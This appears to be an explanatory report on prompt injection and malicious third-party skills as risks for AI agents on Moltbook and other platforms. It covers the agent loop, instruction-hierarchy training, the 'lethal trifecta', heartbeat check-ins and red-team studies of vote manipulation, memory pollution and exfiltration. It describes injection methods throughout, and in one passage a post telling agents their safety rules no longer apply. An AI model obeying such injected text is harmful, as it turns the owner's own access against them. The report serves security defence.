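# Prompt injection and unvetted third-party skills as security risks for AI agents on social platforms

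## What are AI agents doing on social platforms?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it act for its owner with little supervision. The owner is the person or organisation whose accounts, files and money the agent can use. Since the start of 2026, large numbers of agents have been reading and writing on social platforms. Some use Moltbook, a network meant only for agents, and others use the same feeds and chat channels as people. Agents on these platforms read text written by strangers, some of whom write it to take control of the agents, an attack called prompt injection. Many agents also run skills, which are installable folders of instructions, often with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a task. Strangers write many of these too, and a skill runs with the agent's permissions.

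### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs a program around it to send an email or open a file. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Michael Bolin, 2026) describes this program for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request, other instructions, and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a final reply or a request for a tool, which is a short piece of text that names, for example, a command to run. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool. One message from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

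Hannes Rudolph, who works for the foundation behind the popular personal agent OpenClaw, gives an everyday example in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (2026). An owner's brother messages to ask which iPad the owner bought for their father, and the owner tells the agent to find out and answer him. In the loop, the model would first request a search of the owner's email, and the program would run it and return the shop's receipt. The model would then request a message to the brother naming the iPad, the program would send it, and the model would report back to the owner. Throughout, the model only produces text, which the program acts on by accessing the mailbox or the phone.

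A model's context window is all the text it receives at one step, from the owner's orders to the shop's receipt. The window has a maximum size, and a long job can fill it. The program then has to replace the full record with a shorter version, which leaves out some information. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blogger's selection of agents' posts, includes one in Chinese about this problem, from an agent that had opened a second Moltbook account after losing track of the first.

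Agents usually carry information between sessions in persistent memory, which consists of files they write and later reread. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, its agents' memory is stored as plain text files in the agent's workspace. One file holds lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and the program loads it at the start of each session. Dated notes hold the running detail. The model has no other memory between sessions, so an owner can see what the agent remembers by opening the files. But if text from a stranger's post is saved in one of them, the agent can read it again in later sessions, long after the post has dropped out of the feed.

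How much harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach. A typical personal agent has access to its owner's email, calendar and messaging accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a security study of Moltbook by the company 10a Labs, reports that a framework like OpenClaw adds lasting access to the computer's files, the ability to install outside skills, and the ability to run commands on the machine. The ability to run commands probably matters most, because commands can start almost any other program, which lets the agent do much of what its owner can do at the keyboard. If the owner keeps a cryptocurrency wallet on the same machine, the agent may be able to reach that too.

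### OpenClaw and ClawHub

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. After a trademark complaint from Anthropic, which makes the Claude model, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. Reports from that winter call the program by any of these last three names.

The software is free and open source. It runs on the owner's own device and uses an external model, such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. The German broadcaster DW noted that owners talk to it through chat services they already have, such as Discord and Signal. In February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was moving to OpenAI and that a new non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, would look after the project.

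The foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, with work from 933 contributors, much of it to make installation easier. Rudolph says set-up starts from whatever is already on the computer, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and the owner finishes it by talking to the agent. This allows many more people to own an agent. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned anyone who could not run a command line that OpenClaw was "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely."

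Owners extend OpenClaw with skills, which they can download from ClawHub, its public registry. OpenClaw adds skills to the text that the model receives before it starts work, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*. Skills on ClawHub can also run code with access to files and the internet, as Fortune (2026) reported in early February.

### Moltbook

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a discussion forum that works like Reddit, on 28 January 2026. Agents post on topic boards called submolts, and other agents comment and vote. The votes help decide how high a post ranks in the feed. Officially, only agents post, and people watch. Agents use the site through an interface for programs rather than through web pages. Many return on a heartbeat, a scheduled wake-up when an agent checks for things to do without being asked.

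Few of these agents were set up only to use Moltbook. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes them as personal assistants and coding agents that post on the side. One agent in Astral Codex Ten's selection of posts, for example, works for an Indonesian speaker who uses it to remind the family to pray five times a day. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, found a post in which another agent explained how it had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone.

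10a Labs sorted 4,943 of the most discussed posts on Moltbook by topic. Long-term memory was the largest topic, and about a quarter of the posts were about how agents and their tools work. Others dealt with identity, autonomy and financial trading. An agent looking for ways to do its job better will therefore find plenty of advice on Moltbook, but its owner has no control over who wrote it.

In early June 2026, Moltbook reported 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839, or about one in fourteen, were human-verified. A registered agent is simply an account. To verify one, a person claims it with a post on X, as *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) describes.

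Neither number measures activity. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* found only 20,894 agents that had ever posted by 2 February, when the site had about 1.6 million registered. At about the same time, the cloud security firm Wiz examined a database that Moltbook had left exposed and found that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. Nothing stopped a script from registering accounts in bulk. The two findings are consistent with most owners having one or two working agents and nearly all the other accounts being dormant.

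*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) has the longest record of Moltbook, which runs until 6 October. It counted 184,909 agents that had ever posted or commented. This is fewer than the verified total in June, so some verified agents have presumably never done either. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) had already counted 175,036 by 29 March, so most of the growth came in the first two months. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold, although the site still received about 10,000 new posts a day.

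The figure of nearly three million is therefore a poor guide to how many agents an attacker on Moltbook could reach. By autumn, probably fewer than 12,000 agents wrote there in any week. Agents that read without posting are also exposed, because the attack reaches an agent through what it reads, but none of the counts can include them.

Verification ties an account to a person on X, but it does not show that a machine wrote the posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* acknowledges that its data cannot separate autonomous agents from accounts that people operate by hand. People have argued about this since the launch. It is a serious problem for anyone studying machine behaviour on Moltbook, but it matters much less for security. As 10a Labs points out, the attacks are dangerous whether they are delivered by an agent or by a person using an agent's account.

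Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and hired Schlicht and the co-founder, Ben Parr. It seems to have wanted Moltbook's identity verification more than its forum. In an internal post quoted in TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, Meta executive Vishal Shah wrote that the team had given agents "a way to verify their identity and connect with one another." Owners still need an X account to sign up, and terms DigitalToday reported after the sale make them fully responsible for what their agents do.

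### Agents on other platforms

Moltbook is unusually well studied, but given its numbers, it is unlikely to be the main place where agents read text from strangers. An OpenClaw agent in a Discord server can read messages from the whole channel. These messages can affect the agent even if it doesn't reply, because OpenClaw lets an agent end its turn silently after the model has read a group message. On X, users can tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post to get a public reply.

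In autumn 2026, two large companies brought personal agents to people who would never have installed OpenClaw. Meta released Muse to consumers first and, by 30 September, a few weeks later, was also offering it to small businesses (Hale, 2026, *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI*). OpenAI launched its rival, Dots, on 29 September (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Both products handle multi-step tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or sorting email.

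Meta says it built its Muse agent from scratch but took inspiration from OpenClaw, according to InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. Muse is free, and Meta has offered it to people on Instagram. OpenAI first offered Dots, its own agents, to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Dots work inside the office chat services Slack and Microsoft Teams, with text messaging to follow, according to Capelouto's *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (2026).

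Both agents have broad access. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) lists emails, logins and calendar events, and InternetUA adds payment details in some cases. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). This partly separates the agent from its owner's hard disk, unlike running OpenClaw on a home computer. It doesn't protect the accounts the owner has connected, so an attacker who manipulates an agent with email access can still send mail from the owner's account.

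The agents' owners are changing as well. *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots* (Stephen Radochia, 2026) describes these agents as friendlier, easier to use and aimed at people who do not keep up with the latest from the AI companies. Such owners will rarely be able to notice that an agent has started following someone else's instructions.

### The parties and the two routes of attack

Six parties recur in accounts of these attacks. The owner gives the agent its tasks and access, and usually bears the loss when something goes wrong. The agent developer, such as the OpenClaw Foundation, Meta or OpenAI, makes the software that runs the loop, though the model may come from another company. The platform, such as Moltbook, X or Discord, carries the posts and messages. The registry hosts skills for download, and the skill author publishes them there. The attacker tries to make an agent act against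 its owner, for instance by stealing a password or moving money. One party can have several of these roles. Meta develops Muse and owns both Instagram and Moltbook, and an attacker can become a skill author by publishing a skill.

One way to attack an agent is through the content it reads, such as a post, a comment, a channel message or an email. The attacker writes instructions in that content, and the agent's software puts them into the model's context window. If the model treats the text as an order rather than as information, the agent carries out the attack with its own tools. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves the text where the agent will come across it while working, rather than writing to the agent directly as its owner would.

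The other route is through the skills an agent installs. Because the owner or the agent chose to add the skill, its instructions start with more authority than a stranger's post. Its scripts are ordinary programs that, once run, can do damage without deceiving the model. An attacker can also use posts to get a skill installed. Some of the malicious posts that 10a Labs found on Moltbook urged agents to install untrusted skills.

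## Why does a language model follow instructions written by a stranger?

A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's post as one continuous text. Nothing in its design strictly separates the two, so the model must infer from wording, position and labels which parts to follow. An attacker can write a post that the model wrongly treats as instructions to follow.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the text's author instead of the agent's owner. In March 2024, Willison added that it is only prompt injection if an application joins trusted and untrusted text (quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). An agent's software does this every time it fetches a post, because it puts the post in the same context window as the owner's request.

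*The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 OpenAI paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, divides prompt injection into direct and indirect forms according to who supplies the text. In direct injection, the application's own user supplies it, for instance by typing orders into a translation service instead of a text to translate. In indirect injection, a third party supplies it, and the model reads it while working for someone else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can change the score by hiding an order to approve the CV in its text, without any access to the recruiter's system.

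Both forms occur on social platforms. A stranger who tags a public bot and gives it orders is attacking directly, and mostly harms whoever runs the bot. An indirect attacker leaves orders in a thread that someone's agent will summarise, and harms the agent's owner, who may never have seen the thread.

### The first cases

Jon Cefalu of Preamble wrote in a comment on the security blog Schneier on Security (2022) that he had found the flaw on 3 May 2022 and disclosed it to those responsible the same day. It became widely known that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside published examples involving GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. GPT-3 was instructed to translate a sentence, but the sentence contained another instruction, and the model followed that one instead. The next day, 12 September, Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that this was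 a security problem and proposed the name "prompt injection". A Twitter user had used the same phrase in May, but Willison's post made it popular.

Three days later, the attack reached a social platform. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, had a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer people who mentioned remote work. Its software put each person's tweet into a prompt that told the model to respond positively about remote work. Twitter users discovered that the bot would follow new instructions written in their tweets. They made it repeat ridiculous phrases, according to AI Incident Database's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), and Gizmodo reported that it claimed responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. It also revealed its own instructions. This was direct injection, and the damage was limited to embarrassment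 because the bot could only tweet.

In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) named indirect prompt injection and showed that an attacker could leave text where a model would later retrieve it. Most people had previously assumed that an attacker would be typing to the model. One target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open in the browser. The model followed instructions on the page even when the user could not see them.

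Greshake and colleagues listed social media posts among the places where an attacker could leave such text. They also warned that a model might save the text in its memory or email it to other people. In their demonstrations, the attacker often only had to state a goal and the model planned the steps, so the planning ability that makes an agent useful to its owner also saves an attacker work.

### One stream of text

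A model reads its whole context window as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent's software labels each part by role, such as "system" for the standing instructions, "user" for the owner and "tool" for a web page or a post. But the labels are tokens too, and the model uses them, along with every other token in the window, as evidence about what should come next.

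Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the role labels affect a model. They built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and trained them to predict the role label from that activity. The training data was ordinary web text, with identical passages placed under each label. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the labels' effect on the model.

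They then took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output. If the model went by the label, the probe should have classified the messages as tool output. Across the four models they tested, the probe gave a probability of 76 to 88 per cent that the text came from the user, and never more than 20 per cent that it came from a tool. A model represents text that sounds like a user's request much as it represents a real one, even when the text is labelled as a web page.

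A second experiment linked this to behaviour. Ye and colleagues placed the same order, to send away a secret file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the framing around it. Adding a statement that the user had written what followed was enough to push the order towards the "user" end of the probe's scale. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2 per cent of the time when the order scored lowest and 70 per cent when it scored highest. The order never changed, so its content cannot explain the difference. Some framings may also have been more convincing for reasons that the probe doesn't capture.

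Other researchers had already noticed that a developer's instructions lose priority as they get longer. The probes suggest this happens because a passage registers less as system text the further it is from the start. Inserting more system labels did not help.

These results come from models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work. The leading models may be better at telling roles apart, but they also receive roles as labels in a stream of tokens, so any improvement has to come from what they learn.

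### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use a language called SQL to send commands to a database. A poorly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a name. A visitor can then type something that ends the name early and begins a new command, which the database will run. For years attackers used this to copy or delete whole databases.

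The standard defence against SQL injection is the parameterised query. The website's program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats that text as a value, even if it looks like a command. SQL injection became rare on websites as more programmers adopted this and other safer defaults.

In his first post, Willison hoped for something similar, with one slot for instructions and another for data. One version of GPT-3 already had both slots, and text in the data slot could still take control of the model. In April 2023 he added that a real equivalent looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how language models then worked.

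A database handles instructions and data differently. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that a language model makes no such distinction, because it only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. A developer can provide separate inputs for instructions and data, but the model processes both in the same calculation.

A second difficulty would remain even if someone redesigned the calculation. Whether a text is an instruction depends on what the owner wants. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, a 2026 paper on failures in reasoning models, notes that the same email can be mere information in one context and carry a directive in another. If an owner asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent should report a colleague's request for a document. If the owner asks the agent to deal with the inbox, it should act on that request. A database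 never needs to treat a visitor's name as a command, but agents do need to act on other people's words, so software that removed every instruction from incoming mail would prevent them from doing much of their work.

David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone without authority tricks into using its own authority. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. That seems right for current models. It is less clear that it must hold for all future ones, and Ye and colleagues treat how to build a clean internal separation as an open research question.

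### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers have tried to make up for the missing separation through training. Wallace and colleagues taught a model an order of priority called the instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, then anything that arrives through a tool. The model is meant to follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the ones above.

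*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI paper, states the rule more exactly. The model should start with every reply it could give and go through the sources of instructions in order of rank. Each source's instructions rule out the replies that break them, unless that would leave no replies, in which case the model should ignore those instructions. If the developer forbids the model to reveal a PIN, the model should refuse a user who asks for it, because no permitted reply contains the PIN. It should still answer in Spanish if the user asks, because many Spanish replies don't reveal the PIN.

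To teach a model to follow compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They also trained a second model to insert misleading instructions into search results, and trained the first to answer as if those instructions were absent.

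The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model they used, considerably harder to attack, even with kinds of attack missing from the training data. It also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests. The researchers could have taught it never to follow instructions in lower-ranked text, but said this would greatly damage its ability to follow instructions. They still did this for web pages, as a simplification, although their own example of a harmless instruction was a link inviting the reader to click for a basketball score.

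Guo and colleagues went further and trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacking model that kept revising its attempts. The trained model passed every case in OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, up from 44 per cent before training. But people who could also keep revising their attacks still got it to break the ranking on 11.7 per cent of a separate set of tasks, such as guarding a PIN, down from 36.2 per cent.

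Training a model to favour higher-ranked sources of instructions doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. The training changes the model's parameters to make this more likely, but doesn't add a separate step that checks the source before the model acts. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers numbered instructions by priority and found that a model's behaviour could change when they used different numbers for the same ranking. A program that compares numbers would never do this. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give a lower-priority request more internal weight than the instruction meant to overrule it.

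A ranking with more levels also gives a model more to learn. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, from the platform's rules down to tool output, so a model must learn to put the higher level first in ten different pairs.

There is some disagreement about what the training teaches. A model can resist an injection because it detects that the text came from a web page, or because the text resembles attacks from its training. Ye and colleagues think current models rely on the resemblance, which would explain why human attackers so often beat models with nearly perfect test scores. This is probably too strong as a general claim, since both OpenAI papers found gains against unfamiliar attacks, though neither shows that a model reliably identifies where text came from. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal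 Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, argues that even 99 per cent is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will keep trying until something works.

### The lethal trifecta

How much a successful injection costs the owner depends on what the agent can do. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data:

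- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

For the theft to succeed, the attacker's instructions must reach the agent in the untrusted content, and the agent must use its access to collect the private data and then send it to the attacker.

Some ways to send data out are easy to overlook. Besides email, an agent can use any tool that makes a web request, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the data. A link that the agent shows its owner can also send data out if the owner clicks on it.

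Suppose an agent reads posts on a forum and writes its owner a daily summary. It has no other tools and keeps no files. The posts are untrusted content, so a hostile one can distort the summary, perhaps by adding a false warning, but the agent has no private data to steal. It would gain private data if the owner discussed a medical problem in the same conversation, or if it began to keep notes about the owner in persistent memory, even if no one connected a new account.

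The second agent reads posts and the owner's mail, and reports only to the owner. A hostile post might get it to look up a private message, but the owner already has that message. However, if the program that displays the report loads images from any address, an image address in the report can send the message to an attacker. Willison says that researchers have reported this flaw dozens of times. Disconnecting the forum would not make this agent safe, because anyone can email its owner, so the mailbox contains both private data and untrusted content.

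The third agent can also post, which completes the trifecta. A stranger can write a post telling the agent to find something in the mail and publish it in a reply. The stranger can then read the reply like any other visitor. This attack doesn't require breaking into anything, and the agent uses only the tools its owner gave it. A typical OpenClaw agent on Moltbook is at least this exposed, because it can usually reach the owner's files too.

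The trifecta covers only theft of data. An agent that can delete files or make payments can do serious harm without revealing any secrets. If the first agent had a cryptocurrency wallet for tipping good posts, a hostile post could try to make it send the whole balance to the attacker. Willison acknowledges this gap and says that exposing an agent with such tools to malicious instructions could be enough to cause trouble.

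Meta proposed a broader version, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025 (discussed in Willison's *Prompt injection*, 2025). Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Deleting and paying count as changing things. Willison liked the rule but objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can be harmful together even without access to sensitive systems or private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" means any system that matters to the owner's security. On that reading, a wallet clearly qualifies, so the agent that tips posts has all three properties and needs supervision even though it holds no private data.

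### Jailbreaking, persuasion and plain error

People often use "prompt injection" to mean other model failures, most commonly jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past the safety rules that a company has trained into its model. The jailbreaker is usually the model's user, who wants something the company forbids, such as a recipe for a weapon. Willison worries that developers who confuse the two will ignore prompt injection, because they think a forbidden recipe embarrasses the company that made the model but doesn't affect them.

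Sources disagree about whether prompt injection includes jailbreaking. Pillar Security points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, which publish widely used lists of security threats, both treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff used to do the same, but a discussion with Willison and others changed his mind, as he describes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*. The narrower definition, which excludes jailbreaking, is more useful for agents on social platforms because it makes clear that someone other than the owner is giving the orders.

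A post can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Suppose a post tells agents that their safety rules no longer apply and asks them to reply with instructions for making a poison. It is a jailbreak because it tries to override the model's safety rules, and an injection because it comes from a stranger while the agent is working for its owner. If the owner typed the same words, they would be only a jailbreak.

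Persuasion is hard to separate from injection. An owner who asks an agent to find good headphones wants it to read reviews and be influenced by them. A review that praises one brand, even dishonestly, is persuasion, while one that orders shopping agents to rank that brand first is an injection. A post claiming that all experienced shopping agents put the brand first falls in between. It contains no order, but its author may hope that the agent will copy the others instead of comparing the headphones. In a statement that Willison quotes, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, lists biasing an agent's opinion while it shops as one aim of prompt injection.

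One way to distinguish persuasion from injection is by what the text changes. Persuasion changes only what the agent believes about the headphones, while injection changes the task, so that the agent stops looking for the best pair. By this test, the post about experienced agents is persuasion if the agent treats it as weak evidence of quality, and injection if the agent stops comparing. A model that perfectly separated orders from data could still be misled by persuasion.

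A language model can make mistakes even when no one is attacking it. Greshake and colleagues noted that in early 2023, chatbots that searched the web were already getting facts wrong and citing one another's mistakes, though no one had tried to mislead them. An agent that misreads the date in a post and books the wrong day has made this kind of mistake.

In a borderline case, an agent mistakes a harmless post for an order. For example, an agent might describe its morning routine on Moltbook, starting with deleting all mail older than a month, and another agent might read the post and delete its own owner's old mail. This is not an attack, because the first agent didn't intend it, but the second agent made the same mistake that attackers rely on.

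## What does a social feed add to the danger?

On a social network, agents come back on a schedule and read whatever the feed shows them, so an attacker can write one post and wait, without knowing who owns any of the agents that read it. An attacker who uses email has to choose a victim and find an address, and a malicious web page works only if some agent's task leads there.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, compared the channels that a personal agent may check in the background. They rated social platforms high for how often agents read them, how credible the content looks and how easily an attack escapes the owner's notice. An attack through a social platform takes few resources. The same is true of email, which agents read just as often, but the attacker must target a particular person,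 who may also see the message. The researchers rated the likely harm from a social post as medium and from an email as critical. The ratings are worst-case judgements, not measurements. They suggest that a feed mainly helps attacks reach more agents and escape notice, while the damage to each owner still depends on what the agent can do.

### One check-in on Moltbook

An OpenClaw agent joins Moltbook by installing a skill. Its owner sends it a link to a file on Moltbook's site, and the agent installs the skill and registers an account. The skill also has the agent add an entry to its heartbeat file, the list of jobs it checks each time it wakes up. The 30 January version of that entry, quoted in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026), instructed the agent to fetch a second file from the site and follow it if at least four hours had passed since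 the last visit. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), which compared 41 archived copies of the site's instruction files, reports that Moltbook cut the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February.

The security company Zenity examined the files soon afterwards. From Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* and the account by Zhang and colleagues, a check-in went roughly like this:

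1. OpenClaw's scheduler wakes the agent, which reads its heartbeat file.
2. If 30 minutes have passed since the last visit, the agent fetches Moltbook's current instructions.
3. Following them, it checks its private messages and fetches three lists of posts: the 15 newest from the boards and agents it follows, the 15 newest on the whole site, and the top ten in the "Hot" ranking.
4. The model reads the posts and may comment, vote or write a post. It can also use any other tool its owner has given it.
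5. If nothing needs the owner's attention, the agent ends with a short message that OpenClaw does not display.

The instructions described all this as a reminder rather than a strict rule, so agents probably skipped parts of it on many visits.

A post can influence an agent while nobody is watching. In the OpenClaw version of 24 January, which Zhang and colleagues tested, the owner's chat window did not show the wake-up prompt or the tools the agent used. The check-in also ran in the same session as the owner's conversation, so a post the agent read overnight could still be in its context window when the owner asked a question the next morning. The post could then influence the answer without the owner having seen it.

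### Why the owner has to trust the platform

A hostile post works only if the model mistakes a stranger's text for instructions. But the file the agent fetches from Moltbook does contain instructions, and the agent's heartbeat file directs it to follow them. Anyone who controls the fetched file can therefore give the agent orders without disguising them. They can also change the file at any time, so reading it before installing the skill offers little protection.

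Willison saw this two days after the launch and warned that owners were relying on the site's operator to have good intentions and to keep intruders out.

Moltbook's ordinary updates give some idea of how much control this involves. Around 1 March, the site rewrote its check-in file and told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and they attribute the drop directly to the new instruction. That is probably too confident, because posting had surged only a week earlier, from about 12,000 a day, and part of the fall may be the end of that surge. They also had only four days of data after the change. Still, the new instructions reached agents without any owner having to approve them.

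Agents can use Moltbook without fetching instructions from it. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers wrote their own check-in file for their agents, which ran it about every 20 minutes for a week. A local file prevents the site from changing the agent's routine, but the agent still reads strangers' posts.

### Votes and ranking

An agent that fetches ten or fifteen posts at a time reads only what the site puts first. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts on Moltbook get much of the attention, as on human forums. This makes a high position valuable to an attacker.

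On a forum for people, votes help to filter out bad posts. Roughly 10 to 20 per cent of Reddit users' votes are downvotes. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts and more than three million upvotes, so only about 0.6 per cent of votes were downvotes. They also found that a post's length and links hardly predicted its votes, but these are crude measures of quality. The near absence of downvotes is better evidence that voting on Moltbook does not filter out bad posts.

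*Agents in the Wild* (2026) gives a slightly more favourable view of the voters. It found that posts about cryptocurrency got lower scores than others, which it interprets as some natural resistance, though too little to stop coordinated promotion. Perhaps agents recognise the most obvious spam but rarely vote on anything else. If so, their votes would do little to stop a hostile post that reads like useful advice.

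### Cheap accounts

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports about 17,000 owners with an average of 88 agents each, and concludes that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots. But Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents' profiles, found that all but eight had exactly one agent, and declared that there were no bot farms.

Many of the 1.5 million accounts may have had no owner, because a person claimed an agent only after it had registered. Having one X account per agent also doesn't show that each agent belonged to a different person. Of the X accounts that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined, 71 per cent had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median number of followers was zero. Zenity Labs found it easy to create extra email and social accounts, and ran several agents from one place. *Agents in the Wild* also identified clusters of puppet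 accounts behind some of the cryptocurrency promotion.

One person with a few dozen accounts can vote for a post, praise it in the comments and post variations of it elsewhere. Blocking one of those accounts does little to stop this.

### Replies and reposts

Agents on a social feed can spread a malicious post themselves, whereas a malicious web page stays where its author put it. Tran (2026) points out in *Lessons from Moltbook* that one agent's output on Moltbook becomes another's input. An agent that repeats a hostile post passes it on under its own name, possibly to agents that would never have seen the original. Zenity Labs saw agents publish their own versions of its test posts.

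Replies are a weaker route than they may seem, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found few long conversations in which an instruction could pass from one agent to the next. In 85.6 per cent of the threads they studied, nobody answered a comment, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. An author may still read replies without answering them.

### Faked reputation

Agents also consider who seems to believe a claim. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a private copy of Moltbook. Their agents read a post containing bad advice, such as recommending a software version with a known security hole, and then had to advise their owner on the same subject. The researchers varied whether a moderator had written the post and whether all the commenters agreed with it.

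Agreement in the comments misled the agents more than the moderator's authority did. When both were present, an agent configured to be sceptical gave the bad advice in 17 per cent of trials, and one configured to be bold in 61 per cent. An attacker may find it hard to become a moderator, but can produce agreement with a handful of accounts. The agents all used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the posts contained false information rather than hidden instructions, so the result may not hold for stronger models or for prompt injection.

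Reputation scores are no safer to rely on. The Moltbook account with the most karma, the site's reputation score, had 235,000 points and only four posts. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found a similar problem in ERC-8004, a system for listing and rating agents on blockchains. After the study removed ratings from groups of reviewers whose accounts had the same source of funds, 86.8 per cent of the affected agents on the blockchain Base had no valid ratings left. ERC-8004's only defence against self-review checks just the address that submits a rating, so owners can rate their own agents from another address.

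### What limits an attacker's reach

Zenity Labs tried to show posts to as many agents as possible and found this much harder than it had expected. The "Hot" list barely changed, and some posts had been near the top for more than 17 days. Zenity estimated that a new post would have needed about 1,100 upvotes in under a minute to enter the top ten.

That left the lists of newest posts, where automated cryptocurrency spam arrived every few seconds. Zenity estimates in one passage that an ordinary post stayed visible there for less than a minute, and in another that it stayed for five to ten minutes. If agents check in every 30 minutes, at evenly spread times, a post that stays on the list for one minute will reach about one agent in thirty, and a post that stays for ten minutes will reach one in three. Moltbook tried to reduce the spam in mid-February, which made the site more readable, but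 any reduction would also have kept hostile posts visible for longer.

The site also deliberately limited posting. An account could post once every two hours on its first day and once every half-hour after that. Posting the same text twice led to a 24-hour suspension, and another attempt led to a one-week suspension. These rules applied to each account separately, so they were weaker if accounts were easy to create. Zenity still got more than 1,000 agents to open a harmless link by running several accounts and varying its posts.

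Harmless posts also weaken the effect of a hostile one after the agent has read it. When Zhang and colleagues showed agents only the misleading post and then asked them to save anything useful from the session, the bad advice entered long-term memory in 91 per cent of trials. When the misleading post was one of 20, the figure fell to 29 per cent. The share of trials in which the bad advice affected what agents advised in a later session fell from 76 to 18 per cent. An 18 per cent success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of agents.

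### The exposed database

All these limits apply to an attacker who must publish a post and hope that agents see it. For at least a few hours at the end of January 2026, anyone who found the right key could avoid them by editing posts that were already popular.

Wiz researchers browsing Moltbook as ordinary visitors found a database key in the code that the site sends to every browser. With this type of database, the key can safely be public if the site also sets rules for what each visitor may read and change, but Moltbook had not set them. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

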